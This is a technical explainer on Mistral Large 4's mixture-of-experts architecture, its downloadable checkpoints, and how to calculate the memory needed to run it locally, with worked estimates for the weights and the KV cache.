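# Mistral Large 4: its mixture-of-experts architecture and the hardware needed to run it yourself

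## What Mistral Large 4 is and what running it yourself involves

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from the Paris company Mistral AI. It takes text and images as input and writes text, and it can work with about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Mistral gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, up from 675 billion in its previous flagship, Large 3. The company nicknamed it "Le Chonk", after internet slang for a very fat cat. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, traces the name to a joke of June 2026, when people on X and Reddit invented an enormous French model called "Le Chaton Fat".

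Most customers use the model through Mistral's API, sending text to Mistral's computers and getting text back. But Mistral has also published the weights, or parameters, so anyone with a big enough machine can run the model without the company, though the licence restricts selling it as a service. To run it, you download a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters), load it into memory and start a program that does the arithmetic and answers requests. The checkpoint is free to download, and the main difficulty is having enough memory to hold it.

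### From preview to open weights

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, through the API only. It promised to release the weights at the end of the month, and in the meantime had security specialists, partners and state authorities test the model for weaknesses. Franzen reported that the release was planned for 27 October, but the weights came out on 29 October.

Between the preview and the release, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to good results. The published files hold this later version, so test results for the preview come from a somewhat different model. The release also added three levels of reasoning effort (low, medium and high), which set how much working-out the model writes before its answer. This setting matters a lot on a slow home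 machine, because every token of working-out takes time.

Mistral released the weights for Large 4 on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, wrote at 1 pm that day that the new version was already on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. Hugging Face's own welcome post, *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve et al., 2026), has the same date. Some claim that the site still showed the main checkpoint as "upcoming" that day, but the label may have lagged behind the release by a few hours.

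### What there is to download

- The main checkpoint, from Mistral, is in FP8, a format with 8 bits per weight, and runs in vLLM or SGLang, two programs that serve models from GPU servers to many users at once.
- Mistral's second checkpoint is in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip maker NVIDIA, and CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) recommends running it in vLLM on GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.
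- The GGUF files come from Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, in versions from roughly 2 bits per weight upwards, and they run in llama.cpp, an open-source program for ordinary processors, GPUs and Apple machines, or in Unsloth's own desktop app.

Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) also lists GGUF files from ggml-org and another 4-bit version made with AMD's Quark tool.

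GGUF is the most widely supported of these formats. According to *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026), the llama.cpp engine powers the desktop tools Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, and in September Hugging Face added support for running GGUF files efficiently in its Transformers library. However, Unsloth's guide to running the GGUF files, *Mistral Large 4*, specifies a llama.cpp build that supports the model, so an app with an older copy of the engine may well fail to open it.

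### Weights, bits and bytes

A small model might have 10 billion parameters, each a number such as 0.0173. The program multiplies the numbers that represent the text by these parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer. People use "weight" and "parameter" more or less interchangeably. Training sets the weights and they stay fixed afterwards, so running a model means reading the same numbers over and over.

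Eight bits make a byte, so a model with 10 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes 10 billion bytes, or 10 GB. At 16 bits the same model takes 20 GB, and at 4 bits it takes 5 GB. Real files are close to these sizes. Unsloth's *Devstral 2* lists 25 GB of memory for an 8-bit model with 24 billion parameters.

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which makes them less precise. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and four bits only 16. *Day 12｜量化格式解析* (ivanusto, 2026) explains that quantization formats limit the loss of precision by splitting the weights into small groups and giving each group its own scaling factor. The 16 values then only have to cover the range of that one group. The scaling factors also take up space. If 32 four-bit weights share one 16-bit factor, the group takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

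Most quantized files also keep some layers at higher precision than others, so bits per weight is an average, calculated by dividing the file size in bits by the number of parameters. If the file of the 10-billion-parameter model is 6 GB, or 48 billion bits, it has 4.8 bits per weight regardless of its label, which can be misleading. ivanusto compared two files of the same model, both labelled as the 4-bit format MXFP4, in the same program with the same settings, and found a 19% difference in writing speed. One file kept a group of layers at 16 bits, while the other kept them at 8.

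File sizes are usually in GB (a billion bytes each), while a computer's "128 GB" of RAM usually means 128 GiB, and a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide to a different model, lists the same file as 129.4 GB and 120.5 GiB. When a file is close to the size of the available memory, this difference can determine whether it fits.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

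A program that runs a model handles each request in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the prompt. The program can process all the tokens in a 1,000-token prompt together, fetching each weight from memory once and applying it to every token. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 10-billion-parameter model needs about 20 billion operations per token and 20 trillion for the prompt. Prefill time depends mostly on how fast the processor calculates.

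The second phase, decode, writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the program can't process them together and has to fetch all 10 GB of weights again for every token. A modern GPU does the 20 billion operations for each token in well under a millisecond and spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second.

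ivanusto works this through for the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from NVIDIA with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. At 10 GB per token it can't write more than 27 tokens per second. With 4-bit weights it has only 5 GB to read, and the ceiling rises to about 55. So quantization buys speed as well as space.

Apart from the weights, memory has to hold the KV cache. In each layer, a step called attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones, and for this it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token, a "key" and a "value". Recomputing them at every step would be a huge waste, so the program stores them. Suppose the small model has 40 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each at 2 bytes per number. One token then adds

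2 × 40 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 163,840 bytes,

or about 0.16 MB. A text of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 GB of cache, and one of 100,000 tokens needs 16 GB, more than the 8-bit weights. All users of a server can share one copy of the weights, but every conversation needs a cache of its own.

### Four kinds of memory

The weights can be stored in GPU memory (VRAM), in ordinary RAM, in unified memory shared by the CPU and GPU, or on disk. These differ greatly in speed. The last column of the table divides each bandwidth by the 10 GB that the small model reads per token at 8 bits.

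| Memory | Example | Size | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | One NVIDIA B200 | 180 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 800 |
| Unified memory | NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 27 |
| Ordinary RAM | Desktop PC, two channels of DDR5-6400 | up to about 256 GB | 102 GB/s | 10 |
| Disk | SSD on four PCIe 5.0 lanes | several TB | 16 GB/s | 1.6 |

The B200's memory size is one-eighth of the 1,440 GB that Digital Matters gives for a server with eight of them, and its bandwidth is NVIDIA's specification. The RAM and disk speeds are the theoretical limits of the connection, and real parts are somewhat slower. Server boards have more RAM channels than a desktop PC, which makes their RAM proportionally faster. They also take far more RAM. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* describes a private owner who added 1 TB to a machine. According to vLLM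 (2026), NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin servers have about 2.4 times the GPU memory bandwidth of the GB200 generation.

Offloading means splitting the weights between two kinds of memory, and the slower kind then mostly determines the speed. If half of the small model is in a B200's memory and half is in the desktop's RAM, reading the first 5 GB takes 0.6 milliseconds and reading the other 5 GB takes 49, so the ceiling is about 20 tokens per second. That is twice what the RAM could do alone and a fortieth of what the GPU could do if the whole model fitted in its memory.

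### Why store all of it?

The small model above is "dense", meaning every token uses every parameter. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. Each token uses about 52 billion of the 1.05 trillion parameters, or about a twentieth, but the rest still need to be in memory.

However, the next token uses a different twentieth of the model. Each layer picks its sub-networks, or experts, for each token only when the computation reaches that layer. No program can therefore determine in advance which experts it will need, and a page of text is likely to use a large share of them. Digital Matters gives this as the reason every expert has to stay loaded.

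The weights need to be in memory only for speed. A program can leave them on disk and fetch them on demand, but each token uses 52 billion weights, or 52 GB at 8 bits, and the SSD in the table would need more than three seconds to deliver them. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* describes a model with a large lookup table that can stay on an SSD because the program reads only a few rows of it at a time. Mistral Large 4's experts are poorly suited to this approach because every token needs gigabytes of them.

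Advice on which memory should hold the weights depends on the speed the adviser has in mind. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) assumes that all the weights of a model this size belong in GPU memory. Unsloth, which writes for home users, counts RAM and GPU memory together. For MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which uses 23 billion of its 428 billion parameters per token, it still tells readers to plan for enough memory to hold all the weights.

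Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion total parameters determine how much memory a machine needs, and the 52 billion used for each token determine how much data it must read per token. A dense model with 52 billion parameters would need just as much bandwidth, but at 8 bits it would fit on a single B200 with plenty of room left. At the same precision, Mistral Large 4's weights fill six B200s, and the KV cache needs additional space.

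A single user leaves about 95% of the model's memory idle at any moment. A company with hundreds of simultaneous users keeps most of the model busy, because their tokens go to different experts. For the single user, though, slow memory matters less than the model's size suggests, because the machine reads only a twentieth of what it stores. This is why there are guides to running a trillion-parameter model on a desktop machine. Unsloth expect their smallest file to fit on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of unified memory, or on two DGX Sparks. The file is that small because it uses fewer than 2 bits per weight, compared with 8 in Mistral's main checkpoint.

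## How the model is built and how many parameters each token uses

Mistral Large 4 has 72 layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs. The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state, and every layer updates that list in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward step is one large network. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them.

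### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Large 4 reportedly has 128 experts per layer and uses four of them for each token, plus a shared expert that every token passes through. For one token in one layer, the program does the following:

1. The router multiplies the hidden state by a small matrix of learned weights, which gives 128 scores, one per expert.
2. The program keeps the four experts with the highest scores and skips the other 124.
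3. It converts the four scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Each of the four experts processes the hidden state. The program multiplies each output by that expert's share and adds up the results.
5. The shared expert processes the same hidden state, and the program adds its output to the sum.

Write x for the hidden state, F₁ to F₄ for the four chosen experts, s₁ to s₄ for their scores and S for the shared expert. The output of the step is then

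y = S(x) + g₁F₁(x) + g₂F₂(x) + g₃F₃(x) + g₄F₄(x),

where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

If the four highest scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the shares are 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. A fifth expert with a score of 0.49 contributes nothing.

The exponential in this formula is the usual choice, but some models use a different function, and Mistral doesn't specify in its documentation which one Large 4 uses. The best guide is Mistral Small 4, a March 2026 model with the same kind of layer. In the configuration NVIDIA publishes for Small 4, the rescaling in step 3 is turned on.

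Each expert is a small network of three matrices. In Small 4, two of the matrices each turn the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a list of 2,048. The program combines the two lists, and the third matrix turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. That makes 3 × 4,096 × 2,048, or about 25 million, weights per expert per layer.

A mixture-of-experts architecture lets a model have more parameters without using all of them for every token. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with 314 billion parameters, gives this as the reason for the model's design. Each layer has 384 experts and uses eight of them per token, and only 13.2 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token.

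Mistral calls Large 4's design "granular", the usual term for using many small experts instead of a few big ones. Its older Mixtral models had eight experts per layer and used two for each token, which allows 28 pairs. Large 4 uses four of 128, which allows about 10.7 million combinations if any four can be chosen together. This lets the model fit its computation to each token much more closely.

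### Attention

According to Raschka, all 72 layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA). Ordinary attention has many "heads" working side by side, and the KV cache holds a separate key and value for each head. MLA instead stores one short compressed list of numbers per token and derives all the keys and values from it. In Small 4's configuration, for example, the 32 heads would ordinarily need 32 × (128 + 128) = 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. MLA needs only 320, with 256 for the compressed list and 64 for the token's position, so the cache is about 26 times smaller.

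Compression like this doesn't seem to make a model worse. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* cites experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which MLA did slightly better than ordinary attention.

Large 4 combines MLA with a modified version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, that is one token in 512. Some layers reuse another layer's selection instead of scoring the tokens again, and some share keys and values. Sparse selection mostly saves computation. It doesn't shrink the cache by itself, because a token skipped at one step may be selected at the next.

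Layers also differ in how they handle position. Raschka lists three layers that use a scheme called LeRoPE for every one with no position encoding, which works out to 54 layers with LeRoPE and 18 without. LeRoPE is presumably a variant of RoPE, the common method of marking a token's position by rotating its keys and queries. Software needs specific support for these modifications to run the model, so a program that can run another MLA model won't necessarily run this one.

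### Which of these figures come from Mistral

Mistral's documentation gives 1.05 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters, a vision encoder with 1.6 billion parameters and a context of a million tokens. The vision encoder is a separate network that converts an image into a form the language model can process alongside text. It is not used when the input is only text, and at about 0.15% of the total parameters it hardly affects the calculations below.

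The documentation doesn't give the number of experts or layers. Mistral promised more details of the architecture when it launched the preview. The figure of 4 in 128 experts, with a shared expert, comes from Maier's newsletter article *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026). The article gives no source for these counts, but they may well come from Mistral's model card, which Maier cites on another matter. Raschka's entry covers the layers and attention but not the experts.

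Mistral Large 4 probably has 128 experts and uses 4 for each token, like Mistral's two previous mixture-of-experts models, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether all 72 layers have experts, how wide each expert is, and whether the shared expert is the same size as the others. Anyone who downloads the checkpoint can look these details up in its configuration file. In Small 4's configuration, the relevant fields are `n_routed_experts`, `num_experts_per_tok`, `n_shared_experts`, `moe_intermediate_size` and `first_k_dense_replace`, which gives the number of initial layers without experts.

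### 49 or 52 billion?

Mistral's launch post and documentation give 49 billion active parameters. Stanciuc and Raschka give 52 billion, as does the name of Unsloth's download page, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*. Both numbers are right, because the higher one includes the embedding and output layers, as Maier explains. The embedding layer is a table that converts each incoming token into its first hidden state, and the output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token that could come next.

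Mistral has previously counted active parameters both with and without the embedding and output layers. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion including those layers.

A rough calculation supports Maier's explanation. Raschka gives Large 4 a vocabulary of 204,800 tokens, and each of the two layers needs one row per token in the vocabulary, as long as the hidden state. Large 4's hidden state may or may not be as long as Large 3's, which has 7,168 numbers according to ApX, a site that lists model specifications. If it is, the two layers have

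2 × 204,800 × 7,168 ≈ 2.9 billion

parameters, almost exactly the gap between 49 and 52. The vision encoder, with 1.6 billion, is too small to account for it.

The machine reads slightly fewer than 52 billion parameters for each token. It uses the whole output layer every time but looks up only one row of the embedding table. Leaving out the rest of that table brings the figure down to about 50.5 billion. The difference is about 3%, so 52 billion is good enough for estimating speed.

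### The split between always-used and routed weights

The two published totals are enough to estimate how much of the model sits in the routed experts. Let A be the number of parameters that every token uses, and let E be the size of one routed expert, added up over all the layers. In billions,

A + 128E = 1,050

A + 4E = 52.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 124E = 998, so each routed expert (E) has about 8 billion parameters and the rest of the model (A) has about 20 billion. Together, the 128 routed experts have about 1,030 billion parameters, or 98% of the model.

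E is the total for one expert per layer, grouped across layers only for bookkeeping. Expert 17 in the first layer has no connection with expert 17 in the second, and there is no particular reason for a token that uses one to use the other. Assuming all 72 layers have experts, dividing E by 72 gives about 112 million parameters per expert per layer.

The 20 billion parameters that every token uses include the attention weights, the routers, the shared experts, and the embedding and output layers. They make up 2% of the model but almost 40% of the parameters used for each token, so home users often keep them on a GPU and leave the routed experts in ordinary RAM.

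These estimates assume that all routed experts are the same size and that Mistral's totals are accurate to the last digit given. Rounding alone could put A anywhere between about 19 and 20.5, but it barely affects E.

Small 4 is a useful test of the method because NVIDIA's configuration gives the sizes of its parts. The routed experts have 128 × 36 × 25.2 million parameters, or 116 billion, and everything else has about 3 billion. The total, 119 billion, matches Mistral's figure, so the configuration is evidently correct.

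| Small 4, in billions | From the configuration | From the two equations |
|---|---|---|
| E, one routed expert over all layers | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| A, the always-used part | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Share of the model in routed experts | 97% | 96% |

The equations give E almost exactly, but their value for A is far off. Part of the error comes from rounding, which matters more in a small model. But the configuration also gives only 6.6 billion active parameters, including the embedding and output layers, while Mistral gives 8 billion. It isn't clear what accounts for the difference. If Mistral's figure of 52 billion for Large 4 includes a similar excess, the always-used part is closer to 18 or 19 billion than to 20 billion, though the 98% figure would still hold.

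The same arithmetic gives a partial check on Maier's expert counts. If each token used six of 128 experts, A would be 2.9 billion. The embedding and output layers alone would use all of that, leaving nothing for attention, so each token must use fewer than six of the 128. However, 8 of 256 experts, each half the size, would fit the totals exactly as well as 4 of 128. The memory needed is the same in both cases.

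### Why the unused experts have to stay

The model activates 52 billion parameters for each token, although Stanciuc writes "for each task". The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, so a coding task doesn't use one fixed set of experts, and someone who only wants code couldn't simply delete the others. If all 72 layers have experts, the model has 9,216 of them, and each token uses 288 plus the 72 shared ones. If the choices were random, consecutive tokens would have only about 9 of those 288 in common.

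With perfectly even routing, a page of text, roughly 500 tokens, would almost certainly use every expert in the model. A given expert has a 124 in 128 chance of going unused for any one token. The chance that it goes unused for 100 tokens in a row is about 4%, and for 500 tokens it is about 1 in 8 million.

Real routing is less even than this. Some experts are used more than others, and which ones are used most depends on the language and the kind of text. But training doesn't assign each expert a subject, and there is no "French expert" that an English speaker could safely remove. People sometimes delete rarely used experts, which is called pruning. This produces a smaller, different model, and someone has to test what it has lost. If a program skipped an expert that the router had chosen, that layer's output would be wrong, and the error would carry into every later layer.

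A machine running the model has to store all 1.05 trillion parameters, which take 525 GB at 4 bits per weight. People often misread names like "1T-A52B" and assume the second number determines how much memory the model needs. At the same precision, 52 billion parameters would take only 26 GB, which would fit on a single high-end gaming card.

### Compared with Large 3 and Small 4

Large 3 was Mistral's first mixture-of-experts model since Mixtral (*Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Mistral has since deprecated Large 3 and recommends Large 4 as its replacement.

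| | Small 4 | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | March 2026 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| Total parameters | 119 billion | 675 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters, as Mistral gives them | 6 billion | 41 billion | 49 billion |
| Routed experts per layer | 128 | 128 | 128 (per Maier) |
| Routed experts used per token | 4 | 4 | 4 (per Maier) |
| Layers | 36 | 61 | 72 |
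| Context in tokens | 256k | 256k | 1,048,576 |

The expert and layer counts for Large 3 are from ApX.

The active parameter counts in the table aren't quite comparable. Mistral's model card for Large 3 lists a language model with 673 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and a vision encoder with 2.5 billion. So the 41 billion in the table includes the vision encoder, which isn't used for text. It is fairer to compare 39 billion with either 49 or 52 billion, depending on whether the 39 billion includes the embedding and output layers, which Mistral doesn't specify.

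For Large 3's language model, the two equations give an E of 5.1 billion and an A of about 18.5 billion. ApX's dimensions imply 88 million parameters per expert per layer, so an E of 5.1 billion corresponds to 58 layers with experts. Large 3 has 61 layers, so the other three apparently have an ordinary feed-forward network instead. ApX lists a separate size for such dense layers, which is consistent with this. Large 4 could also have a few dense layers, in which case its experts would be slightly larger than 112 million parameters per layer and the 98% would stay the same.

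The routed experts grew from about 654 billion parameters in Large 3 to 1,030 billion in Large 4, while the parameters used for every token grew by only about a billion, which is within the margin of error. Mistral seems to have kept the same number of experts per layer but added layers and enlarged each expert. At the same precision, Large 4 needs about 56% more memory for its weights than Large 3, but reads only about a quarter to a third more data per token.

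## How much memory the model needs, by calculation

The memory needed to run Mistral Large 4 is a sum of four parts:

total = weights + KV cache + working buffers + operating system.

The weights are by far the largest part and the easiest to calculate. The cache depends on how much text the model is handling and for how many people. The buffers depend on the program, and a rough allowance is enough for the operating system.

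### The weights

The weights take as many bytes as there are parameters, times the bits per weight, divided by 8. At 16 bits, that gives

1.05 × 10¹² × 16 / 8 = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes,

or 2.1 TB. At 8 bits it's 1.05 TB, and at 4 bits 525 GB. CodeReport Global gives the same three figures, along with a short script for calculating them. The script rounds to whole tebibytes, though, so for 4-bit weights it would print 0.

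There is little reason to run the model at 16 bits, because Mistral's main checkpoint is already in FP8. Digital Matters' figure of over 1 TB of GPU memory is the 8-bit size. Rounding in the "1.05 trillion" parameters given in Mistral's documentation hardly matters, because an error of 5 billion parameters would change the 8-bit size by only 5 GB.

### Why real files are larger

Part of the extra size comes from scale factors. According to NVIDIA, those in NVFP4 have 8 bits each. One factor covers a block of 16 weights, so the block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. For Large 4 that comes to

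1.05 × 10¹² × 4.5 / 8 ≈ 590 GB,

which is 65 GB more than the plain 4-bit figure.

The standard 8-bit GGUF format adds a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 8.5 bits per weight and the total to about 1,116 GB. Unsloth's 8-bit file is 1,115 GB, so the formula gives a close estimate.

A file is also larger when its makers keep some layers at higher precision. Suppose an NVFP4 file stores only the routed experts at 4.5 bits and keeps the other parameters, roughly 20 billion, at 16 bits. The experts then take 579 GB and the rest takes 40 GB, for a total of about 620 GB. The best estimate for an NVFP4 file that hasn't been inspected is therefore 590 to 620 GB.

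Mistral Small 4 provides an imperfect check on this calculation. *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that the model's NVFP4 version takes about 66 GB on disk. If all 119 billion parameters were stored at 4.5 bits, the file would be 67 GB. If only the routed experts were stored at 4.5 bits and everything else at 16, it would be 71 GB, or 66 GiB. Many tools report GiB but label it GB, so the post is consistent with either layout.

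The gap is wider at low precision. The main example in Unsloth's guide is a 378 GB file that is called "2-bit" but averages 2.9 bits per weight. Multiplying 1.05 trillion weights by 2 bits gives 263 GB, which is 115 GB too low.

### Two formulas for the KV cache

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one key and one value. The cache then takes

bytes per token = 2 × L × H × D × B,

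where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads, D the length of each key or value, and B the bytes per number. IntuitionLabs' *KV Cache Memory* (2026) explains the 2 as one key plus one value.

For multi-head latent attention (MLA) the formula is

bytes per token = L × (C + R) × B,

where C is the length of the compressed list and R is the length of a short extra key that carries the token's position. There is no factor of 2 because the program rebuilds both keys and values from the same list. The documentation of mistral.rs, an independent program for running models, confirms that these two items are all it caches. The cloud company Vultr gives a simpler version without R. For typical values, C = 512 and R = 64, that version comes out 11% too low.

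Large 4 uses MLA in all 72 layers, so the second formula applies. The first is easy to use by mistake, because the published specifications of MLA models still list key-value heads. For Large 3, for example, ApX lists 61 layers, each with 128 key-value heads of 128 numbers. With those figures, the first formula gives 4 MB per token, or 512 GB of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens. The second formula gives 9 GB for the same text. A memory calculator that doesn't account for MLA can therefore overestimate the cache by a factor of more than 50.

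### The cache at 8,000, 128,000 and a million tokens

Mistral's documentation doesn't give C for Large 4. The number should be in the checkpoint's configuration file, probably as `kv_lora_rank`, the name NVIDIA uses in the configuration for Small 4. The calculation below uses Large 3 as a stand-in.

ApX gives Large 3 a compressed list of 512 numbers. It is fairly safe to assume that R is 64. Small 4 has that value, and so does DeepSeek-V3, whose architecture Large 3 seems to share, according to a reply in *Mistral 3 large*, a discussion among llama.cpp users. At 2 bytes per number, Large 3 needs

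61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

If Large 4's compressed list is as long as Large 3's, its 72 layers need

72 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 82,944 bytes per token,

or about 0.083 MB. The table compares these with an older Mistral Large from November 2024, which used grouped-query attention. Its configuration on Hugging Face lists 88 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, which makes 0.36 MB per token.

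| Length of text | Large 3 (stand-in) | Large 3's attention in 72 layers | Older Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (about 16 pages) | 0.56 GB | 0.66 GB | 2.9 GB |
| 128,000 tokens (about 250 pages) | 9.0 GB | 10.6 GB | 46 GB |
| 1,048,576 tokens (about 2,100 pages) | 74 GB | 87 GB | 378 GB |

Only Large 4 accepts a million tokens, so the last row is hypothetical for the other two. With the older design, a full context would need as much memory as Unsloth's 378 GB file.

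The middle column is still an estimate, and it is probably too high. If Large 4's compressed list has only 256 numbers, as Small 4's does, the cache is a little over half the estimated size. Some of Large 4's layers also share keys and values, which reduces the cache further. However, the sparse-attention indexer needs its own key for every earlier token. In DeepSeek's version, this key has 128 numbers of one byte each, which would add about 11% if every layer of Large 4 had one.

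Both the user's text and the model's text count towards the cache, including the model's reasoning before an answer. Unsloth notes that the model uses high reasoning effort by default. Because llama.cpp reserves the whole cache when it starts, the cache's size depends on the context length in the settings, not on how much text has been written. With the context set to a million tokens, it takes up the full 87 GB even for a short exchange.

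### Several users and long coding sessions

ApX calculates the cache size for simultaneous conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with grouped-query attention. One conversation of 4,096 tokens takes 0.54 GB, and 16 take 8.6 GB, more than half as much as the model's 16 GB of weights. Large 4 has about 130 times as many parameters, but by the estimate above, its cache for the same 16 conversations would take only 5.4 GB.

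Long conversations are another matter. CodeReport Global describes an example configuration from Hugging Face that allows up to 16 conversations of 131,072 tokens each. If all 16 were full, the cache would be

16 × 131,072 × 82,944 bytes ≈ 174 GB,

nearly a third of the size of the NVFP4 weights. In practice they are rarely all full at once.

Coding agents come closest to that worst case. An agent reads files, runs tests and adds all the output to its context, so a session can reach 100,000 tokens without the user typing much. A developer running four sessions of 128,000 tokens each would need about 42 GB for the cache. Sessions that begin with the same text, such as long instructions, can share that part of the cache if the program supports it (vLLM calls this prefix caching).

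CodeReport Global also cites a warning from the company Qovery that the cache can become the limiting factor when coding contexts are long. The cache is small compared with the weights, but it has to fit in the memory left after the weights are loaded. A machine with 20 GB left can hold about 240,000 tokens in total, which is less than two full sessions of 128,000 tokens each.

Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. Vultr notes that this choice is independent of the precision of the weights, so a 4-bit model can have an 8-bit or a 16-bit cache. For the 16 full conversations, an 8-bit cache would save 87 GB, about half the memory of a B200. For one person with one 128,000-token session, it would save about 5 GB, which is hardly worth any loss of precision. Using a tenth of a bit less per weight would save 13 GB, more than the whole cache for that session.

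### Working buffers and the operating system

The program also needs memory for intermediate results. During prefill, it processes the prompt in batches and stores a hidden state for each token in the batch. If Large 4's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, like Large 3's, one copy of the hidden states for a batch of 16,384 tokens takes 235 MB at 16 bits per number. The program keeps several copies and other temporary data, which usually take a few gigabytes in total.

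MLA can make the temporary buffers larger. Mistral.rs rebuilds the full keys and values from the compressed lists during attention. In a model with Large 3's 128 heads, rebuilding them for 128,000 tokens at once would take 8.4 GB for one layer. The program can reuse this buffer for the next layer, but it would still be almost as big as the permanent cache. Programs can avoid this by processing the text in pieces, or by rearranging the arithmetic so that they never build the full keys.

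A common shortcut is to add a fixed percentage to the size of the weights for everything else. Mistral AI's page *Mistral Large 2.0* lists 297 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits and 75 GB at 4 bits for a dense model with 123 billion parameters. The weights alone would take 246 GB and 61.5 GB, so both figures include a margin of about 20%.

It's better to calculate the cache separately than to use that rule, because the cache stays the same size when the weights shrink. At 16 bits the rule's margin is 51 GB, enough for that model's full context of 128K tokens, which takes 47 GB. At 4 bits the margin is 13.5 GB, enough for only about 37,000 tokens. For Large 4 the rule allows too much memory. Twenty percent of 525 GB is 105 GB, roughly ten times what one user needs for 128,000 tokens.

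The operating system uses only a small share of the memory on a machine this size. A server without a graphical desktop may need only a few gigabytes, while a desktop with a browser and an editor open can easily use 16 GB.

### A budget for a 512 GB machine

Suppose someone wants to run Unsloth's 378 GB file with a context of 128,000 tokens on a machine with 512 GB of memory.

| Part | Size | Basis |
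|---|---|---|
| Weights | 378 GB | Size of the file |
| KV cache at 16 bits | 10.6 GB | Large 3's attention in 72 layers |
| Keys for the indexer | 1.2 GB | DeepSeek's design, in all 72 layers |
| Vision encoder at 16 bits | 3.2 GB | 1.6 billion parameters, in case the file leaves them out |
| Working buffers | 10 GB | Allowance |
| Operating system and other programs | 16 GB | Allowance |
| **Total** | **419 GB** | |

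The machine's 512 GB of memory is normally 512 GiB, or 550 GB, which leaves about 130 GB free. Even if the seller means 512 billion bytes, 93 GB is left.

The weights make up 90% of the total. The cache and the indexer's keys together come to less than 3%, so even a 50% error in the stand-in figures would not change the result. At the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, the cache and the indexer's keys grow to 97 GB and the total to about 504 GB, which still fits by this calculation.

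Unsloth recommends 310–390 GB of total memory for its 2-bit files. The upper figure leaves 12 GB beyond the 378 GB file, which is enough for a short context on a machine that does nothing else, but falls short of the 419 GB budgeted here. CodeReport Global, citing Hugging Face's guide, gives about 512 GB of unified memory for running the 2-bit files on Apple machines. This is more than the budget, but memory comes in fixed sizes, and a 384 GB machine would be too small.

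### What the sum can't show

The program usually can't use every free byte counted in the budget. Older server programs reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each conversation, long enough for the longest possible text, and most of it stayed empty. According to IntuitionLabs, this wasted 60 to 80% of the cache memory. At 70% waste, a cache of 10.6 GB would occupy 35 GB. PagedAttention, introduced by vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as a conversation grows, and in vLLM's own benchmark it cut the waste to under 4%.

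Splitting the model over several GPUs can multiply the memory the cache needs. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a part of every matrix. With ordinary attention, each GPU stores the cache only for the heads it handles. MLA stores a single compressed list for all the heads, so each GPU needs its own copy. With eight GPUs, the 174 GB from the 16-conversation example would become almost 1.4 TB. The Hugging Face example avoids this with a setting called decode-context parallelism, which divides the cached tokens among the GPUs. Someone who left that setting out could run out of memory despite having calculated the cache size correctly.

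Software can also limit how much memory is available. The vLLM command that CodeReport Global reproduces limits the program to 85% of each GPU's memory, or 153 GB of a B200's 180 GB. On an Apple machine, macOS limits how much of the unified memory the GPU can use, so part of the 130 GB left in the budget may be unavailable unless the owner changes the limit. Vultr says the standard way of moving a cache from the GPU to other memory doesn't work with MLA, so that method can't free up space when the GPU's memory is full.

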